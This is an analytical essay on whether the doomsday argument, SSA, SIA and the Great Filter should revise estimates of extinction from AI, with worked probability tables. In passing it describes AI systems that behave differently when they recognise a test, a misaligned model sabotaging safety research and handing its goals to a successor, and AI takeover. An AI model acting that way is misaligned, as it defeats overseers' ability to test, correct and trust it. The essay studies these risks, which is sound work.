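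Northcott's continuity argument overlooks a difference between the asteroid and AI cases. Astronomers would still share the vaguer asteroid estimate, so departing from it means overruling them. For AI, there is no agreed scientific recommendation to overrule. Someone who raises their estimate from 10% to 30% moves closer to some experts and further from others, and no law of nature shows that they were wrong to do so.

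Thomas acknowledges that talk of chances seems out of place when we compare rival scientific theories, and much of a p(doom) estimate is such a comparison. There may already be a fact about whether present training methods would give a very capable AI goals compatible with ours, but nobody knows it. Someone who gives a 30% probability to incompatible goals is expressing uncertainty about that fact, much like someone who gives a 50% probability that an unmeasured digit of a physical constant is even.

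Some components of the risk could come closer to having a known probability. If engineers ran a safeguard many thousands of times and it failed once in every thousand runs, birth rank would be a poor reason to expect the next run to fail. But the measured rate would apply only if real use resembled the trials, which would not be true of a system that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

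Thomas suggests extending the principle to ordinary judgements of likelihood that take our place in history for granted. If the 10% is such a judgement, the doomsday shift doesn't apply to AI either. Whether it is depends on how the person arrived at it, which wouldn't matter if the 10% were a known chance.

A more limited form of the doomsday argument could still apply to an estimate that combines rival theories. *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* allows birth rank to shift belief between theories that give different chances of doom, but the resulting estimate must stay within the range those theories allow. Someone unsure whether AI was nearly harmless or nearly always fatal would therefore revise their estimate, but someone certain that the chance of doom was exactly 10% would not.

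## Applying the argument to uncertainty about how dangerous AI is

Most people who give a 10% chance of extinction from AI are unsure which account of AI is right, and don't claim to know that the chance is 10%. The accounts differ enormously. Field contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the probability of an existential catastrophe at 99%, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. Someone who takes both seriously will give a probability somewhere in between.

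In *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?*, Randall McCutcheon leaves known chances unchanged, as Thomas does, and lets birth rank affect only this kind of indecision. McCutcheon presents this as the argument Brandon Carter had in mind. Leslie was working "only from rumours about how Carter was running it", but Carter published a general account of reasoning from one's position as an observer in 1983. Its examples all compare scientific theories, such as that life is common or that it is rare on habitable planets, rather than possible outcomes of a chance event.

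### From a coin to a species

Suppose you think a coin is equally likely to be fair or to be biased so that it lands heads a third of the time. You should then give the next toss a 41.7% chance of heads. If it lands heads, your belief that the coin is fair should rise to 60%, because heads is one and a half times as probable with a fair coin. Your estimate of the chance of heads on the following toss should then rise to 43.3%. The first toss affects your estimate for later tosses only by changing what you believe about the coin.

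Leslie defended the doomsday argument in the same way when he wrote that being bitten by a dog is some evidence that the dog habitually bites. He also imagined people who find themselves in a small room. God fills a second room with 90,000 times as many people unless two dice land double six. Leslie conceded that being in the small room gives you no reason to think the dice landed double six if you know they are fair and truly random, but said that it does if you have strong reasons to suspect they are loaded. Leslie thought the randomness of the dice mattered, whereas McCutcheon thinks all that matters is whether you know the chance.

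For the doomsday argument, the unknown bias is how often species like ours die out early. Take a theory on which the chance is 60%, and imagine 1,000 human-like species. Of these, 600 end after 200 billion members and 400 go on to 200 trillion. Counting people in groups of 200 billion, there are 600 + 400 × 1,000 = 400,600 groups in total, and 1,000 of them are the first 200 billion of some species. A random person therefore has about a 1 in 401 chance of being born that early. For a theory on which the chance of early doom is x,

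probability of an early birth rank = 1 ÷ (x + 1,000(1 − x)) = 1 ÷ (1,000 − 999x)

This probability is the theory's weight. You multiply your belief in each theory by its weight, rescale the results to add up to 100%, and average the theories' chances of doom in proportion to these new beliefs. Readers who dislike imaginary species can treat x as the ideal probability of early doom given the true theory. In *Universal Doomsday*, Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013) derived the same weight for a universe that actually contains many civilisations.

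In the example, 600 of the 1,000 early groups belong to species that are about to die out. Someone who knew that the theory was true and that they were born early should therefore put the chance of doom at 60%, the same figure as in the theory. This also narrows the problem of double counting, because the 60% can be an ordinary estimate of what lies ahead. The person has to disregard when they live only in deciding how likely each theory is.

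### Four people who all start at one half

The weight rises from 1 in 1,000 for a theory on which early doom never happens to 1 for a theory on which it always does. Most of the rise comes as the chance of doom nears 100%. Raising the chance from 0% to 50% only doubles the weight, but raising it from 99% to 100% multiplies it by eleven. Beliefs with the same average chance of doom can therefore lead to very different results, as McCutcheon shows with four distributions that all average one half.

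| How belief is spread over the chance x of early doom | Density | Estimate after the weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly around one half | 6x(1 − x) | 66% |
| Evenly from 0% to 100% | 1 | 86% |
| More towards both ends | proportional to the size of ln(x ÷ (1 − x)) | 95% |
| More strongly towards both ends | 1 ÷ (π√(x(1 − x))) | 97% |

Someone certain that the chance of early extinction was 50% would keep that estimate. Gerig and colleagues show that someone who considers only chances of 0% and 100% possible would reach the same result as the standard doomsday argument, which here is 99.9%. The standard argument in effect assumes that either every species like ours dies early or none does.

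McCutcheon does not claim that any of the four distributions fits humanity, but suspects that Carter would have chosen one that gives more weight to the ends of the range. Carter thought the typical time for intelligent life to evolve could plausibly be much shorter or much longer than the lifetime of a star, but that a close match was much less plausible. Similar reasoning about extinction would leave late doom with a probability of perhaps a few percent.

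The new estimate is always an average of the chances of doom under the different theories, so it can't be higher than the highest or lower than the lowest. If the chance is 60% under the most pessimistic theory you take seriously, the new estimate can't exceed 60%, whatever the population ratio. The standard argument has no such limit, and will raise a 10% estimate to 99% even if you think that no account of AI supports more than 60%. The limit makes little difference for people who refuse to rule anything out, because their range extends almost to 100%.

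### Easy, hard and nearly hopeless alignment

Evan Hubinger's essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) describes a range of possible difficulties for alignment, following a graph by his Anthropic colleague Chris Olah. Alignment might be trivial, or as hard as building the steam engine, running the Apollo programme or solving the P versus NP problem in mathematics. Hubinger thinks little evidence so far rules out the Apollo level, but he is somewhat sceptical that alignment is as hard as P versus NP.

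A simplified version has two theories. In one, alignment is easy and the chance of doom is 2%, while in the other, alignment is hard and the chance is 60%. Someone who finds them equally probable has a p(doom) of 31%. The weights are 1 in 980 for the easy theory and 1 in 401 for the hard one, so birth rank favours the hard theory by a factor of about 2.4. This raises belief in the hard theory from 50% to 71%, and p(doom) from 31% to 43%. The standard doomsday shift would have raised p(doom) to 99.8%.

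Now suppose the person gives 45% to each of these theories and the remaining 10% to a third, on which doom is nearly certain.

| Theory | Chance of doom | Belief before | Weight | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is easy | 2% | 45% | 1 in 980 | 4% |
| Alignment is hard | 60% | 45% | 1 in 401 | 11% |
| Doom is nearly certain | 99% | 10% | 1 in 11 | 85% |

The estimate now rises from 38% to 91%. Nearly all of the increase comes from a theory the person gave a 10% chance of being right. Even if they gave it only 1% and divided the rest equally, their estimate would rise from 32% to 62%.

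The result also depends on what "nearly certain" means. If the third theory puts the chance of doom at 95%, the final estimate is 72%, and if it puts it at 99.9%, the final estimate is 98%. The person's p(doom) before the weighting is between 37% and 38% in every case. I doubt that anyone studying AI could say which version of the third theory should be assigned the 10% probability.

 

If every theory gives humanity a chance of survival well above 1 in 1,000, the new probability of survival is close to the harmonic mean of those chances. For the easy and hard theories, the chances are 98% and 40%, and their harmonic mean is 57%. This approximation does not depend on the population ratio. If late doom meant 200 quadrillion people instead of 200 trillion, the 43% and the 91% would both stay the same to the nearest percentage point.

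The ratio matters again if a theory makes survival practically impossible. Suppose the person who divides their belief between easy and hard reserves just 0.1% for a theory on which doom is certain. They end at 64% with a population ratio of 1,000, and at 99.9% with a ratio of a million. Gerig and colleagues point out that the argument can multiply a belief by at most the population ratio, so a possibility that starts well below 1 in 1,000 can be ignored when the ratio is 1,000.

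### The spread behind a p(doom)

The person with the 10% estimate can't apply this version of the argument until they have said what the 10% is an average of.

| What the 10% consists of | Estimate after the weighting |
|---|---|
| Certainty that the chance is 10% | 10% |
| Half on a chance of 5%, half on 15% | 10.3% |
| 90% on a chance of 5%, 10% on 55% | 14% |
| 90% on a chance of 1%, 10% on 91% | 50% |
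| 90% on a chance of 0%, 10% on 100% | 99% |

People rarely publish this information. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) argues that the uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance, not randomness, and that a single probability doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. An expert who says 25% may have strong evidence on both sides or almost none on either. Lohn wants policymakers to also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. Those answers would help, but the weighting also depends on how much belief lies on chances above about 90%.

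Bates drew a more optimistic conclusion from the spread in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay contest entry with a best estimate of 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI. That figure is the geometric mean of many simulated forecasts, which gives low-risk worlds more influence than the ordinary average does. But the ordinary average is the right probability to bet on before considering birth rank, because a world with a 50% risk adds fifty times as much to the overall risk as an equally probable world with a 1% risk.

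Because the extreme theories matter so much, the evidence for them deserves the closest inspection. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyse arguments about AI on a long-running podcast. Of the root disagreements between optimists and pessimists about existential risk, about 40% concerned causes and effects, 26% forecasts and 19% present facts. Yampolskiy and LeCun disagreed mainly about whether AI's abilities will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

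Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Nobody has kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely, and an existential catastrophe allows no second attempt. This is a good reason to think that nobody can guarantee safety, just as nobody can guarantee that an airliner won't crash, but it is a weaker claim than a 99% chance of disaster. The stronger claim requires a failure that is both very likely and impossible to recover from.

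That point also came up in the comments on Hubinger's essay, where one reader argued that developers can fail many times and learn from it, using each well-behaved model to supervise a slightly smarter one. Hubinger answered that a misaligned model might sabotage safety research and give its successor its own goals, so the failure would go unnoticed. Even so, he put the probability of catastrophe below 50% for each scenario he had described.

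The forum post *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* (2026) questions whether evidence can settle such disputes, because each year without a disaster fits theories that the danger is low and theories that it is high about equally well. Survival alone does little to distinguish between these theories, but some findings can. In early 2024 Hubinger gave a 5% to 10% chance that training a model only to predict text would produce catastrophic misalignment. He later lowered this to between 1% and 5%, because much larger models had remained predictors. He had put the danger from training models to pursue goals in the world over long periods at 20% to 25%, and in late 2025 he thought developers had not yet really tested it.

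*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues that we might not be safe even if the technical problem is easy, because careless developers could still fail to solve it. If the easy theory gave a 20% chance of doom instead of 2%, someone who found the easy and hard theories equally likely would start at 40% and move to 47% after considering their birth rank. The starting estimate is higher than with the 2% figure, but birth rank raises it less because the two theories' estimates are closer together.

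### Which unknowns about AI count as theories

This version of the argument requires a distinction between theories and chance events. For McCutcheon, a theory must be necessarily true if it is true at all, so that it holds for everyone in our position, including people whose histories might have gone differently. Much of what people don't know about AI is already determined, but that isn't enough to make a claim about it a theory in this sense.

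Whether training on long tasks pushes learning systems towards seeking power depends on how learning works, so the answer would be the same for any species that used such training. That makes it close to a theory in the required sense. Whether one company's existing model conceals bad goals also has a fixed answer, but a slightly different training run might have changed it. Suppose the person's 31% estimate came entirely from doubt about that model, and such runs were known to go wrong half the time. Every species in that position would face a 31% risk, so the doomsday argument would not change the estimate. If the doubt were instead about a general law of learning, the argument would raise the estimate from 31% to 43%.

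Real estimates mix claims about every species with claims about humans in particular. Yampolskiy's claim that lasting control is impossible would apply to every species. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky also argues for near-certain doom, but his reason is that people are not on course to solve the problem in time and on the first critical try. He does not claim that a solution is impossible in principle, so a more patient species might survive.

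This difference has a large effect on the numbers. Suppose half of all human-like species develop AI as hastily as we do, and the other half so cautiously that their risk is 2% whichever theory is true. On the near-certain theory, only about half of all species would then die early, and its weight would fall from 1 in 11 to about 1 in 496. The estimate that rose from 38% to 91% would instead rise only to 46%. Our own danger is the same in both cases. The estimates differ only because we compare ourselves with different species, and research on AI could not settle whether the cautious ones belong in the comparison.

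Olum makes a related complaint about the standard argument. If a quantum event decides our fate, the argument fails on interpretations of quantum mechanics in which both outcomes happen, and Olum finds it strange that the likelihood of a disaster should depend on which interpretation is true. McCutcheon's version avoids that case, but it makes the answer depend on whether a fact could have been otherwise. A claim about an unmeasured digit of a physical constant would count as a theory if the constant had to have its value, but not if the value varied between universes.

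### The objection that the weights cancel

Supporters of the Self-Indication Assumption reject the weighting because they also count their own existence as evidence for theories with more people. In the example with 1,000 species, the easy theory produces 980,020 groups of people and the hard theory 400,600, so their existence favours the easy theory by a factor of about 2.4. Being born early favours the hard theory by the same factor, so the two effects cancel and the 31% does not change.

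McCutcheon accepts this reasoning for chance events within a theory but not for the choice between theories. The main support for this distinction is a thought experiment of Bostrom's. Physicists have narrowed the search for a final theory to two candidates, one of which predicts a trillion times as many observers as the other. A philosopher tells them not to bother with the experiment that would decide between them, because the theory with more observers is a trillion times as likely to be true. Most people find this inference presumptuous, and McCutcheon's rule does not allow it.

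Olum accepts the philosopher's reasoning but suggests that a theory's starting probability might need to be lowered in proportion to the size of the universe it describes, which would cancel the advantage of larger universes. McCutcheon replies that this works only if the expected number of observers is finite, and it is hard to see what could justify that assumption. Without it, the rule makes one certain that the universe is larger than any given size. The reply shows a difficulty with Olum's position, but not that McCutcheon's is right. McCutcheon describes the paper as mainly an account of Carter's practice and does not claim to improve on the intuition behind the thought experiment.

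Gerig (2012), in *The Doomsday Argument in Many Worlds*, tries to keep the shift towards early extinction while accepting that existence is evidence. Gerig compares existing to winning a lottery in which more people means more winning tickets. But if there are so many civilisations that every possible person almost certainly exists somewhere, then existing no longer favours long-lived civilisations over short-lived ones. An early birth rank still favours theories on which most civilisations die out early. Gerig admits that this argument fails if actual people are always few compared with possible ones. A supporter of SIA would also deny that existing ever stops being evidence. *Universal Doomsday* calculates what follows from denying SIA but does not settle whether to deny it, and its three authors could not agree about SIA.

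## Allowing for doubt about the sampling rule

The standard doomsday shift and McCutcheon's limited version both need SSA or something close to it, and many philosophers reject SSA. The person with the 10% estimate may side with them and still admit that they could be wrong. The obvious way to allow for this is an average:

revised estimate = c × (estimate if the argument works) + (1 − c) × (estimate if it fails)

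Here c is the person's credence that the argument works. With a population ratio of 1,000, the full shift raises a 10% estimate to 99%. If c is 10%, the revised estimate is 0.1 × 99% + 0.9 × 10%, or about 19%. If c is 1%, the revised estimate is about 11%.

The increase can never be larger than c. An increase of one percentage point hardly matters to someone who starts at 10%, but it matters more to someone who starts much lower. A person who starts at 0.1% and gives the argument a 10% chance of being right ends at about 5%, fifty times higher, and nearly all of that 5% comes from an argument they think is probably wrong. The average can move much less under McCutcheon's version, which barely changes some 10% estimates even for someone who is sure that version is right.

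### Where the credence could come from

In *A Meta-Doomsday Argument*, Turchin estimates c. He treats the argument's validity as a case of *logical uncertainty*, the kind people have about a mathematical statement that nobody has proved or refuted. For example, someone who has not calculated a distant digit of pi can reasonably give a 10% chance that it is 9. Turchin counts 8 authors who support the doomsday argument and 11 who oppose it, which gives 42%. He then weights the authors by h-index, a measure of how much other researchers cite them, and gets 74%. Two thirds of this goes to versions that predict extinction within a few centuries, which makes about 49%.

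The arithmetic contains two slips. Turchin divides the opponents' total h-index by 20, although there are 11 of them, and correcting this lowers the 74% to 62%. He also gives the stronger versions two thirds of the weight, but three quarters of his supporters (six of eight) hold them. With both corrections the result is 47%, so the slips nearly cancel.

The list of names is a bigger problem. It counts Vilenkin as a supporter of the argument and Olum as an opponent, though they wrote *Universal Doomsday* together. It also counts Bostrom as a supporter, while the text calls his position uncertain. Katja Grace, another listed supporter, has a different argument for doom, which starts from SIA. Turchin concedes that the metric is imperfect and that a prominent argument attracts people who want to refute it. The count is weak evidence, yet the result depends heavily on it. Setting c at 42% would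 raise the person's estimate from 10% to 47%, instead of to 19%.

There is also some doubt about whether c is a probability of anything. The digit of pi has a value that anyone with a computer can check. *Against Self-Location* (2024) suggests that there may be no fact about how people should divide their belief between worlds in which they could find themselves. The forum post *Anthropic probabilities and cost functions* holds that probabilities of this kind do not exist until someone specifies preferences. ("Anthropic" here refers to reasoning from one's own existence as an observer, and has nothing to do with the company.)

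Sleeping Beauty's best answer can depend on which measure of error she wants to minimise. Suppose she must state a probability of heads each time she wakes, and is penalised by the square of her error. To minimise the total penalty over all her awakenings, she should say one third. To minimise the average penalty per awakening within each outcome of the toss, she should say one half. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) similarly identifies the reference class, the group one reasons as a random member of, with the people Beauty cares about. On this view, a 10% credence that SSA is correct is a bit like a 10% credence that the mean, rather than the median, is correct.

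A person can be unsure about that view too. They could let c stand for the chance that there is a correct rule and that it is SSA, and the average would still make sense. Or they could give a separate figure for each rule instead of averaging. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, which estimates how common expanding alien civilisations are, considers SSA, SIA and a decision-theoretic approach. Reporting "10% on SIA, 99% on SSA" would tell a reader more than reporting 19%, though the person would still have to decide which figure to act on.

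### How SIA cancels the shift

The average assumes that the estimate stays at 10% if the argument fails. SIA has exactly this effect in the standard example. It multiplies the probability of each future by its total population N, and birth rank then divides by the same number:

starting probability × N × (1 ÷ N) = starting probability

Olum points out that this leaves the chance of disaster at the level that ordinary evidence about hazards supports. The cancellation is exact for any number of futures and any population ratio.

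Olum defends SIA with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms on heads, or a thousand on tails. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. SSA makes heads 99% probable, and SIA leaves it at one half. To decide between them, Olum replaces God with an experimenter who has a large pool of volunteers. If she picks volunteers at random, your being picked favours tails by a hundred to one, and your low room number brings the odds back to even. If she had promised you a place however the coin landed, being picked would not be evidence either way, and the low number would make heads 99% probable. SSA therefore treats you as someone with a guaranteed place. At most ten people could have had that guarantee, since heads fills only ten rooms, and Olum sees no reason to think that anyone is guaranteed to exist.

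He adds that SSA behaves oddly as the smaller group shrinks. Suppose tails creates ten billion people and heads creates fewer. Before you look at your room number, the probability of heads under SSA is one half whether heads creates a billion people, a hundred or one, but it drops to zero if heads creates nobody. Under SIA, the probability falls smoothly as the number shrinks.

Ćirković, in *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, judged several such arguments flawed or at best inconclusive. A recent proposal also keeps the doomsday shift without adopting SSA alone. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, multiply the chance that a person with exactly your memories exists by the chance of being that person among all observers. If the description of you leaves out your birth rank, a future with N people offers N chances for you to exist. The chance of being that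 person is then 1/N, and the chance of having your birth rank is another 1/N. The product of all three is 1/N, so the doomsday shift remains. They call this factor relatively modest. It may be modest compared with strong evidence about population, but in the standard example it is still a factor of 1,000.

Their rule avoids the main problem with SIA, which implies that Bostrom's *Presumptuous Philosopher* reasons correctly in telling physicists not to bother with their experiment. Brewer and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a woman has spent her whole life in a cell and her only evidence is her own existence. Without the selection step, and with a prior spread evenly over orders of magnitude, she becomes 99.9% sure that life arises on more than one in a thousand suitable planets.

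Olum's suggestion that theories of larger universes should start out less probable is a way of dealing with cranks. Someone could claim that every planet has an unimaginably large number of copies on "other planes", and SIA would favour the claim unless its starting probability were correspondingly small. Olum compares this to a stranger who asks for a dollar today and promises ten tomorrow. Most people would refuse, even if the promise were ten million, so their trust must shrink at least as fast as the promise grows. This is a sensible way to treat strangers and cranks, but it is harder to apply to two theories that physicists take equally seriously.

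SIA also creates a problem for the 19% estimate. Suppose the person gives SSA 10% and SIA 90%, and treats them as rival factual hypotheses. Before learning their birth rank, a follower of SIA would be almost sure of late doom and would expect a rank in the trillions. A follower of SSA would consider a rank near 117 billion about 91 times as probable as a follower of SIA would. Learning the rank should then raise the credence in SSA from 10% to 91%, and the estimate of early doom to 91% as well. To stay at 19%, the person must hold c fixed while updating everything else. They can defend this by saying that SSA and SIA are instructions for using evidence and make no predictions, but then they can no longer treat the two as rival factual hypotheses.

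### SIA and the empty sky

The reasoning of the woman in the cell implies that life is common, yet astronomers have found no sign of a civilisation spreading between the stars. Something must stop nearly all dead matter from producing one, and Hanson calls it the *Great Filter*. It could be an early barrier, such as the difficulty of starting life, or a late one that destroys civilisations at about our stage.

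Grace (2010) argued in *SIA doomsday* that SIA favours the late barrier. Robin Hanson reported the argument the same year in *Very Bad News*, with a diagram of three possible worlds that have three planets each. In each world a barrier stops all but one of the planets. It comes before life in one world, before intelligence in another and before space colonisation in the last. A civilisation like ours therefore exists on one planet in each of the two early-barrier worlds and on all three planets in the late-barrier world. Three of the five positions we could occupy are in the late-barrier world, where the danger is still ahead, so the probability of that world rises from one third to 60%. With a million planets in each world instead of three, the late barrier becomes almost certain.

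The post *SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument* discusses why SIA gets around the original argument but not this one. A long human future and a short one each contain exactly one person with your birth rank, so SIA ends up favouring neither. But a late barrier means that more civilisations reach our stage, so more people are in our position now. SIA therefore favours a late barrier, and no later step cancels this. SIA may not block every other related argument either, since Mogensen thinks the argument from our apparent importance escapes it.

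Hanson had adopted SIA years earlier and liked that it blocked the doomsday argument, but he now drastically increased his estimate of existential risk. Grace's thesis later compared three rules, of which at most one can be correct. According to its abstract, quoted in *Katja Grace waxes Meteuphoric* (2015), all three imply a higher risk of extinction than people otherwise think, though SSA gives different results with some parameters. Someone who rejects SSA for SIA therefore can't assume that they should keep their 10% estimate.

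### Whether AI could be the barrier

Grace and Hanson both noticed that AI takeover is an exception, because an AI that kills its makers and then spreads from star to star would not leave the sky empty. If such AIs often ended young civilisations, we should see what they had built, so they can't be the barrier. The argument should raise the probability of nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other hazards that leave nothing behind, but raise the probability of AI takeover much less or not at all.

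The exception depends on what deadly AIs do after killing everyone. Suppose the person thinks the barrier is almost certainly behind us. In that case they give an 8% chance to an AI that kills everyone and spreads visibly, 1% to one that kills everyone and then stops, and 1% to other causes of extinction. They also give a 0.1% chance to a late barrier, where a million civilisations reach our stage and all die out. Half are killed by AIs that then stop, and half die from other causes. SIA multiplies the odds of the late barrier by a million.

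| Outcome | Before SIA | After SIA |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone and spreads visibly | 8% | 0.008% |
| AI kills everyone and then stops | 1% | 50% |
| Another cause kills everyone | 1% | 50% |
| Humanity survives | 90% | 0.09% |

The probability of extinction from AI has risen from 9% to 50% because the person gave one percentage point to AIs that stop. If the person had been sure that a deadly AI would always spread, the probability would have fallen from 9% to less than 0.01%. In both cases, early extinction from some cause is almost certain, as it is under SSA, so splitting belief between the two rules would no longer keep the estimate near 19%.

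Several authors describe AIs that could pass the test. *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024) considers whether AI explains why we have detected no other civilisations. According to the summary in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026), which attributes the proposal to Garrett, AI may end or destabilise civilisations before they can settle a second planet. Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, thinks falling birth rates are the barrier, but the machines he describes could also pass the test, because he expects them to remain unconscious tools that stop working once their makers are extinct.

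For AI to be the barrier, though, nearly every AI that ended a civilisation would have to stop there and not spread. In the example, AI ends half a million civilisations. If one in 10,000 of those AIs went on to spread, there would be fifty for us to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* finds it hard to explain why a civilisation with autonomous industry would not send out at least quiet probes. An AI that could defeat all of humanity and run the economy afterwards could presumably send them too. This difficulty does not arise for a pathogen, because it cannot reach another star. AI could still contribute by helping someone to design the pathogen, and the exception does not cover that.

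The AIs might also spread without our noticing. *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020) suggests that they would ignore us, and that their communications would not reach us because they are not meant for us. This would remove the exception but also undermine Grace's argument, since an empty-looking sky would no longer be evidence of a barrier.

So the exception holds fairly well for the kind of takeover that most worries AI researchers, but it does not show that such a takeover is unlikely. If life almost never starts and we are alone in the visible universe, nobody else there has built a dangerous AI, so we can learn nothing about ours from seeing none in the sky.

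The barrier argument has its own problems. *SIA won't doom you*, whose author had first accepted the argument, objects that it ignores time, since we know roughly how old the galaxy is. If civilisations began to appear only recently, none may have had time to spread, and no barrier is needed. *[Resolved] Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* raised an objection to the argument that its author later withdrew. If advanced civilisations run vast numbers of simulated people with experiences like ours, SIA also favours worlds in which some civilisations survive long enough to do so. A modeller in the forum discussion of *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* reports that SIA does not imply doom once the model includes these simulations.

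A late barrier need not kill anyone. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* describes an article by Popov, who argues that civilisations may come to rely on AI for decisions and that the AI may talk them out of expanding through the galaxy for prestige. Such a civilisation would be as invisible from a distance as an extinct one. If humanity took that advice and stayed on Earth, it could still last long enough for its end to count as late doom.

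## What existential-risk researchers do with the argument

Existential-risk researchers often discuss the doomsday argument, but few have published estimates that rest on it. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, gathered 67 published claims about the probability of existential hazards and compared ten methods for producing such figures. Their discussion of the doomsday argument cites only four people for using it to produce one: Gott, Leslie, Fergus Simpson and Willard Wells.

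They judged each method on four criteria. *Rigour* is how well it uses the scarce evidence, and *uncertainty* is how well it deals with what nobody knows. *Accessibility* is how easily a small research group can apply it, and *utility* is how far the results help people to choose policies or explain a risk to others. The ratings run from very low to high and are informal judgements. These are the ones for five of the ten methods:

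| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doomsday argument and similar reasoning | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Surveys of experts | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Structured questioning of experts | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |

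The first row also covers the Great Filter and the simulation argument, which links our prospects to the chance that we live in a computer simulation. But Beard and colleagues found no usable risk estimate from either, so in practice the row covers only the doomsday argument.

In the review by Beard and colleagues, the doomsday argument is the only method to get the lowest rating on three criteria. They note that people have used it to justify very different figures, and seldom repeat the calculation with other assumptions to show how much the answer changes. They think it appeals partly because it is so easy to use. The researcher Seth Baum replied that there is a trade-off between a method's rigour and its accessibility. Beard, Rowe and Fox accepted this in *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), but thought the field could easily improve on both.

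Existential-risk researchers still see a use for the argument. A Bayesian estimate starts from a prior, and in most sciences a poor prior does little harm because there is plenty of evidence to correct it. Evidence about extinction is so sparse that the prior can decide the answer, so anything that improves the prior could help. Beard and colleagues say that Leslie and Wells used the argument for this purpose. Leslie in fact considered birth rank after the other evidence, but the order doesn't affect the result.

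### Forecasts from years and from births

A prior of this kind depends heavily on whether one counts years or births. Gott assumed that we observe humanity, now about 200,000 years old, at a random moment in its history, and forecast that it would last between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. Sober criticises this forecast. Gott's assumption also puts the risk of extinction in the coming year at about 1 in 200,000, or 0.0005%.

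Simpson counts births in *Apocalypse Now?*. If r people have been born so far, the formula there for the chance that humanity ends within the next B births is

B ÷ (B + r)

Simpson takes r to be about 100 billion and assumes 140 million births a year, which makes the risk for the coming year 0.14%. Simpson also allows for r being up to three times larger or smaller. A smaller r raises the risk more than a larger one lowers it, so the average is about 0.17%, which Simpson gives as 0.2%.

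This is roughly 300 times Gott's yearly risk because of population growth. The past year is one of humanity's 200,000 years, but it accounts for about one in 700 of its births.

Rounding has made Simpson's result look larger than it is. Beard and colleagues report it as a 20% chance that we will not survive the next century, but compounding an annual risk of 0.2% over a century gives 18%. Simpson's own figure for extinction before 2100 is 13%.

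The prior probability of extinction by 2100 could therefore be 13%, based on births, or about 0.04%, based on years. Suppose the evidence about AI is ten times as probable if humanity dies out by 2100 as if it survives. The first prior then rises to 60% and the second to 0.4%. Beard and colleagues are right that priors matter more when evidence is scarce, but this makes it hard to recommend a method whose answer depends so much on whether one counts births or years. Defenders of the argument do have a reason to prefer births, since SSA is about observers, not years.

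Simpson warns against starting the count at a recent landmark, such as the invention of nuclear weapons. Few people have been born since then, so the formula would predict an early end. If we started with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, humanity would have an even chance of ending within about four years. We can always find a recent landmark, and we can't see the ones still to come.

Simpson also presents the forecast as immune to SIA. In the paper's model, each civilisation is an urn and each of its members a numbered ball. Someone pours all the balls into one large urn and draws one. The ball is more likely to come from a big civilisation than a small one, which is the effect that SIA's supporters rely on. But a low number suggests that civilisations in general are small, because big ones would fill the large urn with high numbers.

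This depends on Simpson's model fixing the total number of balls, so that if civilisations are twice as big on average, there are half as many of them. A supporter of SIA could reply that how often civilisations arise has nothing to do with how long they last. If we fix the number of civilisations instead, bigger ones mean more observers, and SIA cancels the evidence from a low number, as it does in the standard example.

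Even if Simpson is right about SIA, 13% looks modest next to the standard example, in which the probability of early doom rises from 5% to 98%. This is partly because the 13% covers a shorter period. Early doom in the standard example allows about six more centuries and 83 billion more births. Simpson's formula gives about a 42% chance of extinction within that many births, using the newer count of 117 billion people born so far.

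The standard example also has only two possible futures, so any probability taken from late doom goes to early doom. Simpson allows any total number of humans ever born. The formula gives a 58% chance that the total is between 200 billion and 200 trillion, and only a 0.06% chance that it is larger. It therefore counts as strongly against a very long future as Leslie's version does, but it spreads the probability over many shorter futures.

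For the person with the 10% estimate, the most important difference is that Leslie's version multiplies odds based on a study of hazards, whereas Simpson's uses no evidence about hazards. With the same birth figures, Simpson would have arrived at 13% even if nobody had invented nuclear weapons or computers, so the 13% is neither a corrected p(doom) nor something to add to one. Simpson compares it with the 19% chance of extinction by 2100 in a study by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, but the two figures are probably close by luck.

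### What Bostrom and Hanson rely on

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) describes a direct and an indirect way of estimating the danger. The direct way is to list everything that could go wrong, give each item a probability and subtract the total from one to get the chance of success. The indirect way uses general features of our situation, which avoids many guesses about future technology. Here Bostrom considers the doomsday argument, the lack of any sign of alien civilisations, the simulation argument and possible biases in how people judge risk.

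Nick Bostrom writes that the doomsday argument may be sound in theory, but that applying it to our case "would be a mistake" because humanity does not meet some of its conditions. He thinks the probability of an existential disaster is at least 25% and perhaps considerably higher, counting disasters that people survive but that permanently ruin their prospects. Beard and colleagues think he reached this figure by updating a prior that came from analytical arguments, which would not have included the doomsday argument.

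Bostrom does not seem to have rejected the doomsday argument for being too abstract. He ranks the ways intelligent life on Earth might suddenly end, roughly in order of probability. He puts the possibility that we live in a simulation and somebody shuts it down third, ahead of a badly programmed superintelligence in fourth.

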